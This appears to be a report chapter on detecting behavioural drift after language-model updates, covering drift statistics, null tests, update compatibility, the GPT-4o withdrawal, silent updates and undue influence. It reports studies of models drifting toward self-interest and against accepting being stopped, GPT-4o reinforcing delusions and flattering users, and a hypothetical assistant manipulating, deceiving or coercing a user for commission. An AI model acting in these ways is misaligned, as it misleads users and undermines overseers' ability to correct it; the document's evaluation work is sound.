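Here *x* is a request of the kind real users make, and *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the outcomes the two versions produce. If the outcomes differ for 12 of 200 requests, the estimate of *D* is 6%.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic counts improvements and deteriorations alike. It also misses any change in content that leaves the type of outcome the same, such as when an assistant still answers the administrator but stops warning her.

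*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, contains examples of both a large *D* and a change that *D* misses. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June, so the outcome changed for at least three-quarters of them. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times, so its *D* would be close to zero, but it gave a different opinion on 27% of the questions.

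The formula also assumes that a version always chooses the same outcome for the same request. If an assistant gives a warning 90% of the time, at random, two runs of the unchanged assistant will differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of requests. The evaluator therefore has to compare each version with itself as well. When Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the opinion questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was a real change.

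A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at that setting. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the smaller of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. These figures include every difference in wording, so they overstate how often the meaning changed.

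### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

The 2023 study became famous for its results on mathematics and programming. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

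In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a particular prompt even if the model can still do the task when prompted differently. They also found faults in the tests. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so both were guessing. The programming test had rejected code only because the June version put extra text around it.

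Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and found that the share of correct programs had risen between the two versions, from 52% to 70%. They also added composite numbers to the primes test, but GPT-4's accuracy on this balanced test still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded those with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones, such as the even number 16,450, which the March version could identify as composite. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and its replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version.

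The objection therefore changes the explanation for the drop in performance more than the finding itself. If a new prompt restores the old performance, the system never lost the ability, but a user whose program no longer runs still has a problem. A drift test should include cases with different right answers, so that a system that always gives the same answer doesn't appear skilled. It should also score format and content separately.

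### How much of a difference is noise?

Suppose an assistant leaves out the warning in 10% of the answers that need one. An evaluator puts 200 independent questions, or probes, to the old version and 200 to the new one. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. About 95% of such comparisons will show a difference of less than 1.96 × 3, or 5.9 points, by chance alone. If the old version leaves out 20 warnings and the new one 31, the rise of 5.5 points is within the noise.

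If the true rise is exactly 6 points, the test will miss it about half the time because random variation will put the result below the threshold. The evaluator can catch a rise at least 80% of the time only if it is about 2.8 standard errors or more, which is 8.4 points here. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% that reliably would take nearly 1,800 independent probes per version.

Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes many replies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. Published rates of misalignment (harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour) in open models are often below 1%, which means many studies have reported changes too small to detect reliably with the number of replies they collected.

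### Checking the instrument before using it

Kaplan's remedy is to calibrate a drift test before trusting it. The evaluator checks that the test shows no drift when nothing has changed and that it responds to changes of known size. Kaplan did this with two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such phase.

The test starts with 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not require, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another AI model wrote six paraphrases of each question, giving 180 probes per topic. A third set contains 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the percentage in the category Kaplan defined as aligned.

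Kaplan then compares the two versions probe by probe, so a difficult question affects both scores. The six paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so they do not count as six independent pieces of evidence. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled in the missing-warnings example, the noise margin would grow from 5.9 points to 10.2.

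The next check is the *null test*, which compares an unchanged system with itself. Each version answered every probe twice. Across 40 combinations of model, training and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without this check, a researcher could easily have reported a 3-point gap as drift.

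To supply the known weights, Kaplan deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers, called the *dose*, from none to all across the copies. Kaplan then compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because any extra training can change a model. Even training on correct answers lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

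Kaplan also measured the sources of the noise, scoring the same replies twice to estimate the scoring model's contribution and using the null test to estimate that of the tested models' own randomness. In the six comparisons broken down this way, the scorer accounted for 2–16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73–96%. Evaluators should therefore spend money on more questions before a better scorer. A consistent bias in the scorer largely cancels out because it affects both versions, but a change that the scorer cannot recognise will go undetected.

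The last step is to report how much drift could have occurred despite a finding of "no change". Without reasoning, the Qwen copy trained on 25% harmful answers scored 4.7 points lower on self-interest than the copy trained on correct answers. The 90% interval ran from a drop of 9.2 points to a gain of 0.3, so the drift was not statistically significant. Reporting only the lack of significance would mislead readers, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 9 points.

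### Reasoning can keep drift out of the answers

Kaplan's most striking result came from running the same fine-tuned copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the self-interest score compared with a copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
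| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

A copy of the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful looked unchanged with reasoning on, but had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

In a separate run, just 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the drift at the 75% dose from 20.9 points to 4.7. Meaningless filler of the same length may also have reduced it, but the effect was smaller and less certain. Reasoning may help because the medical examples contained none, so training on them mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every copy's score towards 100%, which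 leaves less room for differences between copies, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

If a person's assistant always reasons, a drift measurement near zero accurately describes the answers they get, although Kaplan writes that reasoning "hides" the drift. That measurement may no longer apply if somebody changes the reasoning setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off and reporting which setting was used.

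It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because both models were small and Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and did not test any provider's updates. The method is easier to reuse than the numerical results. An evaluator could replace the questions about self-interest with paraphrased database questions and keep the pairing, the null test and the bounds.

### The same model in two places

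A precise test can still measure the wrong product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared what people see in ChatGPT with what researchers get when they call the corresponding model through the API. The study covered GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded. It used API endpoints (the addresses at which programs reach a model) that OpenAI's documentation describes as a way to evaluate the models behind the chat product.

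The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 opening messages for each of the four combinations of model and interface. The openings involved conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and open-ended speculation. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user. Simulating users this way has its own problems. For the chat product, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

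Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative and four positive behaviours. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the research assistants' average score per turn. The totals are rounded to one decimal place, with standard errors in brackets.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
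|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.7 (1.5) | 7.4 (1.3) | 2.0 (0.7) | 2.3 (0.4) |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.3 (0.1) | 2.4 (0.7) | 5.1 (0.8) | 3.2 (0.7) |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

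In the chat product, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much negative behaviour as GPT-4o. GPT-5 still scored close to one per turn for sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy or their interests.

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the product, and GPT-5 looked somewhat better. Kirgis and colleagues treat both gaps as real, but the evidence for the GPT-5 gap is weak. If we treat the conversations as independent, the gap of 5.3 in GPT-4o's negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error. For GPT-5, the gap in negative behaviour is less than half its standard error, and the gap in positive behaviour is just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

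The study cannot show what caused the gaps. Even if the underlying model is the same, the two interfaces may differ in fine-tuning, system prompt, tools, quantization or safety filters. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might route sensitive conversations to a different model, and nothing indicated that the API did this.

Averages over 20 turns concealed large differences in timing. In the chat product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to a similar degree in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half, which a five-turn test would have missed. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early in a conversation but began to escalate rapidly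 after about turn 7.

A change during a conversation is harder to interpret than a change between versions because the inputs also change. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so a more alarming conversation could have led an equally consistent model to give different answers. To separate the effect of the inputs from drift in the model's behaviour, an evaluator could ask the same question at turn 2 and turn 18 in several conversations with prepared histories.

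The research assistants agreed only moderately about individual turns. Their scores correlated at 0.41 for single behaviours and 0.52 for the totals of positive and negative behaviour. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.73 for whether a reply referred the user to help, but only 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main results hold whichever grader they use. The totals are therefore more dependable than the score for any one behaviour, and the scores for harmful advice are of little use.

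The most dramatic result comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who in October 2025 compared their API results with August results for the same 14 openings from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. With GPT-5 as the grader both times, GPT-5's endpoint showed roughly ten times more negative than positive behaviour in August, and a similar imbalance towards positive behaviour in October. GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's change.

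There was no null test, so nobody knows how much two sets of 14 conversations would differ on the same day, though chance alone would be unlikely to produce a complete reversal. OpenAI says that the endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so it is expected to change, and the reversal is not evidence about pinned versions. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day, since their own GPT-4o results held for two months.

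### Clear changes that do not matter, and small ones that do

Some methods can detect changes that no user would notice. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method averages several readings from each of two dates and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the readings between the dates many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

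Tracking the probabilities a model assigns to output tokens can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes on 29 of them. They did not try to identify the causes, which could include new hardware as well as new weights. The method is best used to decide when to run a slower test with real tasks, and it requires an API that returns these probabilities. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, returned them.

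Large samples can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In the example of the missing warnings, using 20,000 probes per version instead of 200 shrinks the noise margin from 5.9 points to 0.6. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test how large a change would matter. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but did not commit to that figure before measuring.

That threshold should depend on how much time the fault wastes. If an overlooked missing warning wastes four hours and an invented command option wastes five minutes, as assumed earlier, a rise of 1 percentage point in overlooked missing warnings adds an average of 2.4 minutes per answer, while a rise of 10 points in invented options adds only half a minute.

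A small average change can also hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven traits into one score, which showed no significant change for the copy of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice. But that copy's self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan later repeated the measurement with new questions and found a drop of 12 points. This was partly to allow for the fact that traits picked for their large effects tend to show smaller effects when measured again.

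An overall error rate doesn't show how errors are spread across users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. If 1,000 people send equal numbers of requests and 0.8% of the answers are bad, that could mean that everyone gets one bad answer in 125, or that eight people get only bad answers.

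Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and unaffected users could truthfully report that everything was fine.

Abbas and colleagues want limits on serious failures to hold for each affected group as well as on average. This is sensible, but checking it takes many probes. Suppose an update raises the rate of omitted warnings by 40 percentage points for the one user in ten who writes in a language other than English, and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The average rises by 4 points, which is inside the noise margin for 200 probes. Looking only at the 20 probes in other languages gives a margin of almost 19 points, which can reveal a 40-point rise but would usually miss a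 15-point one. Checking many small groups also produces false alarms, because about one comparison in 20 will cross the 95% threshold by chance. An evaluator who suspects that one group is worse off should write new probes for that group and repeat the comparison.

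## What does an update do to users, and when must a system be tested again?

An update can improve a system's scores and still cause people who had learned to work with the old version to make mistakes. Users form a *mental model*, an idea of what a system does and when it fails, and use it to decide which answers to check. This mental model stays the same when an update changes the system.

### A better model and a worse team

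Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnosis model most helpful for her older patients. An update raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new mistakes on older patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the model for these patients and makes worse decisions than before.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the research behind that example, call an update compatible if it avoids such new errors. Their score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

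Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose again that the database administrator uses an assistant that is right on 95% of questions about indexes and 55% of questions about licences. She has learned this pattern, so she accepts index answers without checking them, but looks up every licence answer and corrects any mistake. Her provider could release either of two updates, and she asks 500 questions on each topic.

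| Version | Index answers right | Licence answers right | Assistant alone | Compatibility | Assistant with administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 475 | 275 | 75% | – | 97.5% |
| Update A | 425 | 425 | 85% | 660/750 = 88% | 92.5% |
| Update B | 485 | 315 | 80% | 750/750 = 100% | 98.5% |

Update A is the more accurate of the two, so a provider looking only at accuracy would choose it. But it gets 65 index questions wrong that the old version got right and fixes only 15 of the old index errors, so the administrator passes on 50 more wrong answers than before. She could prevent this by checking index answers too, but she would first have to notice that something had changed, and the extra work would double her checking.

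The score gives all new errors equal weight, although some do more harm than others. Update A introduces 90 new errors, but the administrator would catch the 25 that concern licences. An evaluator who knows which answers people leave unchecked can calculate the score for those answers alone. For index questions, which people leave unchecked, the score is 410/475, or 86%.

Bansal and colleagues tested how model updates affect people working on a simulated assembly line. Participants handled a long series of cases, deciding each time whether to override an AI model's advice, and learned when to trust it. At cycle 75 the researchers updated the model. When the new model was more accurate overall but made errors in cases where participants had learned to trust the old one, the joint performance of person and model dropped. Compatible updates, which avoided such errors, let the team benefit from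 the higher accuracy. The simulation leaves out the specifics of real problems so that researchers can study how people learn a model's pattern of errors. Chatbot users rarely meet so clear a pattern, so they may have less to unlearn after an update, but they may also take longer to notice that the pattern has changed.

Ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on any of the three high-stakes classification tasks that Bansal and colleagues examined. They therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

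New loss = usual loss + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes the update more compatible and usually less accurate. In their tests, the first increases in λ added a good deal of compatibility with little loss of accuracy. However, only those who train the model can use this remedy, and most organisations that use language models do not train them.

### Does this happen with language models?

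Randomness in a system's output also lowers the compatibility score, so the score needs a null test that compares the unchanged system with itself. If an assistant gets each question right on a random 90% of runs, it would score only 90% against itself. If it then scored 88% after an update, randomness would account for about 10 of the 12 points lost.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* cites work by Echterhoff and colleagues that found negative flips in language-model updates that had improved overall. It also reports a small trial in which the researchers gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts, three to five times each. Login and database code mostly kept working across versions, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one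 of them the next, under the same model name. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but with so few runs it could as easily be chance.

These tests examine models and don't show how people respond to updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that even a bare notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) suggests that users are more flexible. In logs from a public chatbot site, people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 seemed to explore afresh instead of simply carrying over their old habits. But they had chosen the model and knew it was new. Someone whose assistant changes overnight under the same name has no such cue, and is in a position closer to that of the doctor with the older patients.

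### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some users lose more than accuracy when a model changes, because they have become attached to it or use it for therapy. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the number of posts about personal attachment and therapy on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum began to grow faster from the day GPT-4o was released.

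On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted his promise: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

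On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that later models now offered more control over personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is small, but it equals 1,000 people in every million. The 0.1% may be a share of all ChatGPT users, including people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and developers could still use it through the API.

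Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that called the change forced or imposed mentioned users' rights more often (52% against about 15%). Lai treats the loss of choice as a key catalyst of the protest, but only 31 posts called the change forced or imposed, and the association between that wording and mentions of rights cannot show what caused the protest.

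Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Both studies describe committed protesters, since people who were glad to see the model go would not post under a hashtag for keeping it.

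*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, using other forums to allow for background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The rises were larger on several measures when the change cut off more of what sustained users' relationships with the AI, or when the company gave users less help with the transition. However, the selection of events favours finding distress, because events that didn't cut off access altogether were included only if they had provoked a documented negative reaction. Expressions of distress on a forum can also rise because distressed people join it, even if nobody's state of mind has changed.

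The average over 30 events also does not show how large the effect was for GPT-4o. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that compared reactions to the arrival of GPT-5 with reactions to an update that removed erotic role-play from the companion app Replika. Both drew a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of having lost the companion altogether.

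*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the protesters' complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. The study ran 14 scripted conversations about distress and companionship five times each with GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and an automated tool scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
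| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change and that users were noticing a shift in how the models handled risk. The second and third rows support the claim that this shift occurred. The first row is only weak evidence that empathy stayed the same, because all three models score near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see, and the researchers used their own scoring tool. They also tested GPT-5-mini, not the full-size models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. They used the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently there than in the chat product. No users took part, so the study cannot show what users noticed.

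Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the version people were protesting about. Wu points out that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o. The API name that followed the chat version disappeared on 17 February 2026, and the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024.

The case also shows a limit of the compatibility score, which requires right answers. If a user's goal is to talk to one particular character, no successor can serve that goal, however accurate it is. The withdrawal could still be justified. OpenAI counted less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and GPT-4o did much more to reinforce delusions in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. A provider can reduce users' distress without keeping the model. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end, especially if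 they were strongly attached.

### What outsiders can find out

The removal of GPT-4o was public. A *silent update*, by contrast, is a change to a deployed system that affects users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API on questions such as whether they document changes in behaviour, give notice of retirements and name the exact version they tested for safety. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

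Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but none let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one evaluated. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its safety report, but outsiders cannot check that the same weights, system prompt and filters are in use. No company with a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. Model names can also be misleading. The identifier "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

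One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not prove bad conduct. Abraham and Bucknall make a good case that the gap is a choice. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator verify later that nothing has changed. Outside testing is only a partial substitute for disclosure, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid or could discourage it.

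Laws and codes often require new documents or tests after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
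| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |

The faults in Claude Code show how the triggers would work. The new line in the system prompt and the lower reasoning setting would have set off the component trigger on the day Anthropic introduced them, before anyone had measured harm. Only a drift test could have caught the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because it was an accident and Anthropic could not have logged it as a planned change. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that providers might tune their systems to the reference prompts.

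All three triggers concern the system. Update A in the administrator's example might not set off any of them, because a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85% may not cross a threshold. A usability evaluator would need a further trigger, such as a fall in compatibility on tasks where people no longer check the system's output.

### How long a test result lasts

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asks how long an audit of a language model remains valid. In September 2025, Facchini had four models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. The successors of the unavailable models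 favoured the same founders by different amounts.

Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift', in which the model's name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Either can make an audit out of date without any sign of this in the audit or the model's replies. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. The providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases Facchini could check.

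The first audit still showed a regulator what to look for, so "expiry" is a little too strong for these results. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs across the three rounds of testing, although the first audit's numbers were out of date. With only one surviving model, the study cannot show how quickly such numbers usually become outdated. Results about users probably become outdated in two ways, since people's habits change as well as the model. A finding that users miss most omissions may hold for several versions, but the exact share they miss applies only to one version and one group of people.

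*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) states the general rule that an organisation should act only if its confidence in a decision, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand, and that the threshold should be higher when mistakes are worse. Confidence falls as evidence ages, so the same old usability test might justify keeping a holiday planner in service but not a tool for prescribing drugs.

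### Approving changes in advance

In the US, manufacturers can make some changes to a medical device without a new application for each one. They submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance's recommendations are not binding.

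A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which must be specific and keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes, which specifies the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which results count as a pass, and how it will release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, the manufacturer of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner and commit to releasing the retrained version only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours. The manufacturer cannot release a change under the plan if the change fails the test or falls outside the plan.

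The guidance treats users mainly as people to keep informed. The labelling should tell them that the device has such a plan and may change. After an update, it should describe what changed and how the device now performs. Most chatbot users are told less. But a version that finds 90% of tumours may miss different tumours from its predecessor, including kinds that radiologists had stopped double-checking. A manufacturer could guard against this by setting a minimum compatibility score in the protocol and requiring a planted-error test with radiologists for any update that scores below it.

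The approach suits a device with one narrow purpose better than it suits a general assistant, whose provider cannot list every use in advance. A hospital or company that builds on such an assistant can still write a plan for its own uses. *Test Before You Deploy* similarly recommends setting minimum results for each kind of risk, testing every new version against them and holding back any update that fails. Holding an update back works only if the old version stays available.

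### When is another test worth it?

Testing everything after every change is impossible. "deepseek-chat" changed about every two months, so a three-month user study of it would always have been out of date by the time it finished. Requiring a user study before any change would also have delayed fixes such as Anthropic's repair of Claude Code's prompt and OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of an update that made GPT-4o flattering.

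A rough calculation helps with the choice. Suppose that testing an update takes 60 hours of work and five days. A good update saves users 20 hours a day, so the delay costs them 100 hours. A bad one wastes 200 hours a day and, without a test, stays in service for ten days before anyone notices, which costs 2,000 hours. If the test always catches a bad update, and *p* is the probability that an update is bad, testing first pays when

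2,000 × *p* > 60 + 100 × (1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 7.6%. If the update repairs a fault that is costing users 500 hours a day, the delay costs 2,500 hours and the break-even point rises to about 57%. An urgent fix should then usually go out first and face the test afterwards. The sum leaves out harms that no saved hours can offset, such as a missed tumour.

An automated comparison of old and new answers may take an hour, so an evaluator can run it after every announced change, and on a schedule to catch unannounced ones. Studies with people can wait until that comparison shows new errors in work that users don't check, the system takes on a new purpose or a new group of users, or an agreed time has passed since the last study. Returning to an earlier version is the quickest repair, and it seldom needs a full study if users have not already adapted to the newer version.

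## When is an AI system's influence on its users undue, and how is it measured?

A new version of an assistant can pass every comparison with the old one and still push users harder towards something its provider sells. Suppose the database administrator asks whether her team should pay for a backup service, and the assistant's provider earns a commission on it. The answer will influence her decision, as she intends. The table shows five ways the assistant could influence it, using distinctions from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study.

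| Form of influence | How it works | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | Compares the price of the service with the nine hours her team spent restoring a lost table |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all open | Lists the paid service first, with its box already ticked |
| Manipulation | Gets around or weakens the person's reasoning | Writes that a responsible administrator would not gamble with her colleagues' work |
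| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Claims that the free backup tool no longer gets security fixes |
| Coercion | Takes options away | Refuses to release her existing backups until she subscribes |

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Both meet the definition of undue influence because they bypass or weaken a person's own reasoning. Coercion fits the definition poorly, because the administrator can reason well and still conclude that she has to pay. Coercion is wrong for a different reason, and users tend to notice it without an evaluator's help. The ticked box may or may not be undue influence. If she sees it and leaves it ticked because she wants the service, her reasoning is intact, but a design that works only when people overlook the box bypasses their reasoning.

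### Method or result?

People disagree about whether influence is undue because of its method, its result or both. Suppose an assistant makes a user feel guilty about his family until he has a lump examined, and the doctor catches a cancer early. He has nothing to complain about if only the result counts, but if the method counts too, the assistant wronged him a little by working on his guilt instead of telling him the risk. A sound method can also lead to a bad result, as when an assistant gives someone an honest and accurate argument for a fund that later collapses.

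Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. In their terms, manipulation always does process harm, because it doesn't respect a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) also separate whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. In their view, whether it is wrong depends on whose interests the influence serves, how vulnerable the person is, whether the step can be undone and how much power each side has.

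For an evaluator, the method an AI system uses to influence its users is a better basis for defining undue influence than the results, which depend on luck and may take years to appear. But under a test based only on method, a clumsy appeal to guilt can count as undue even if it influenced nobody, so the evaluator also needs to know its effect on users.

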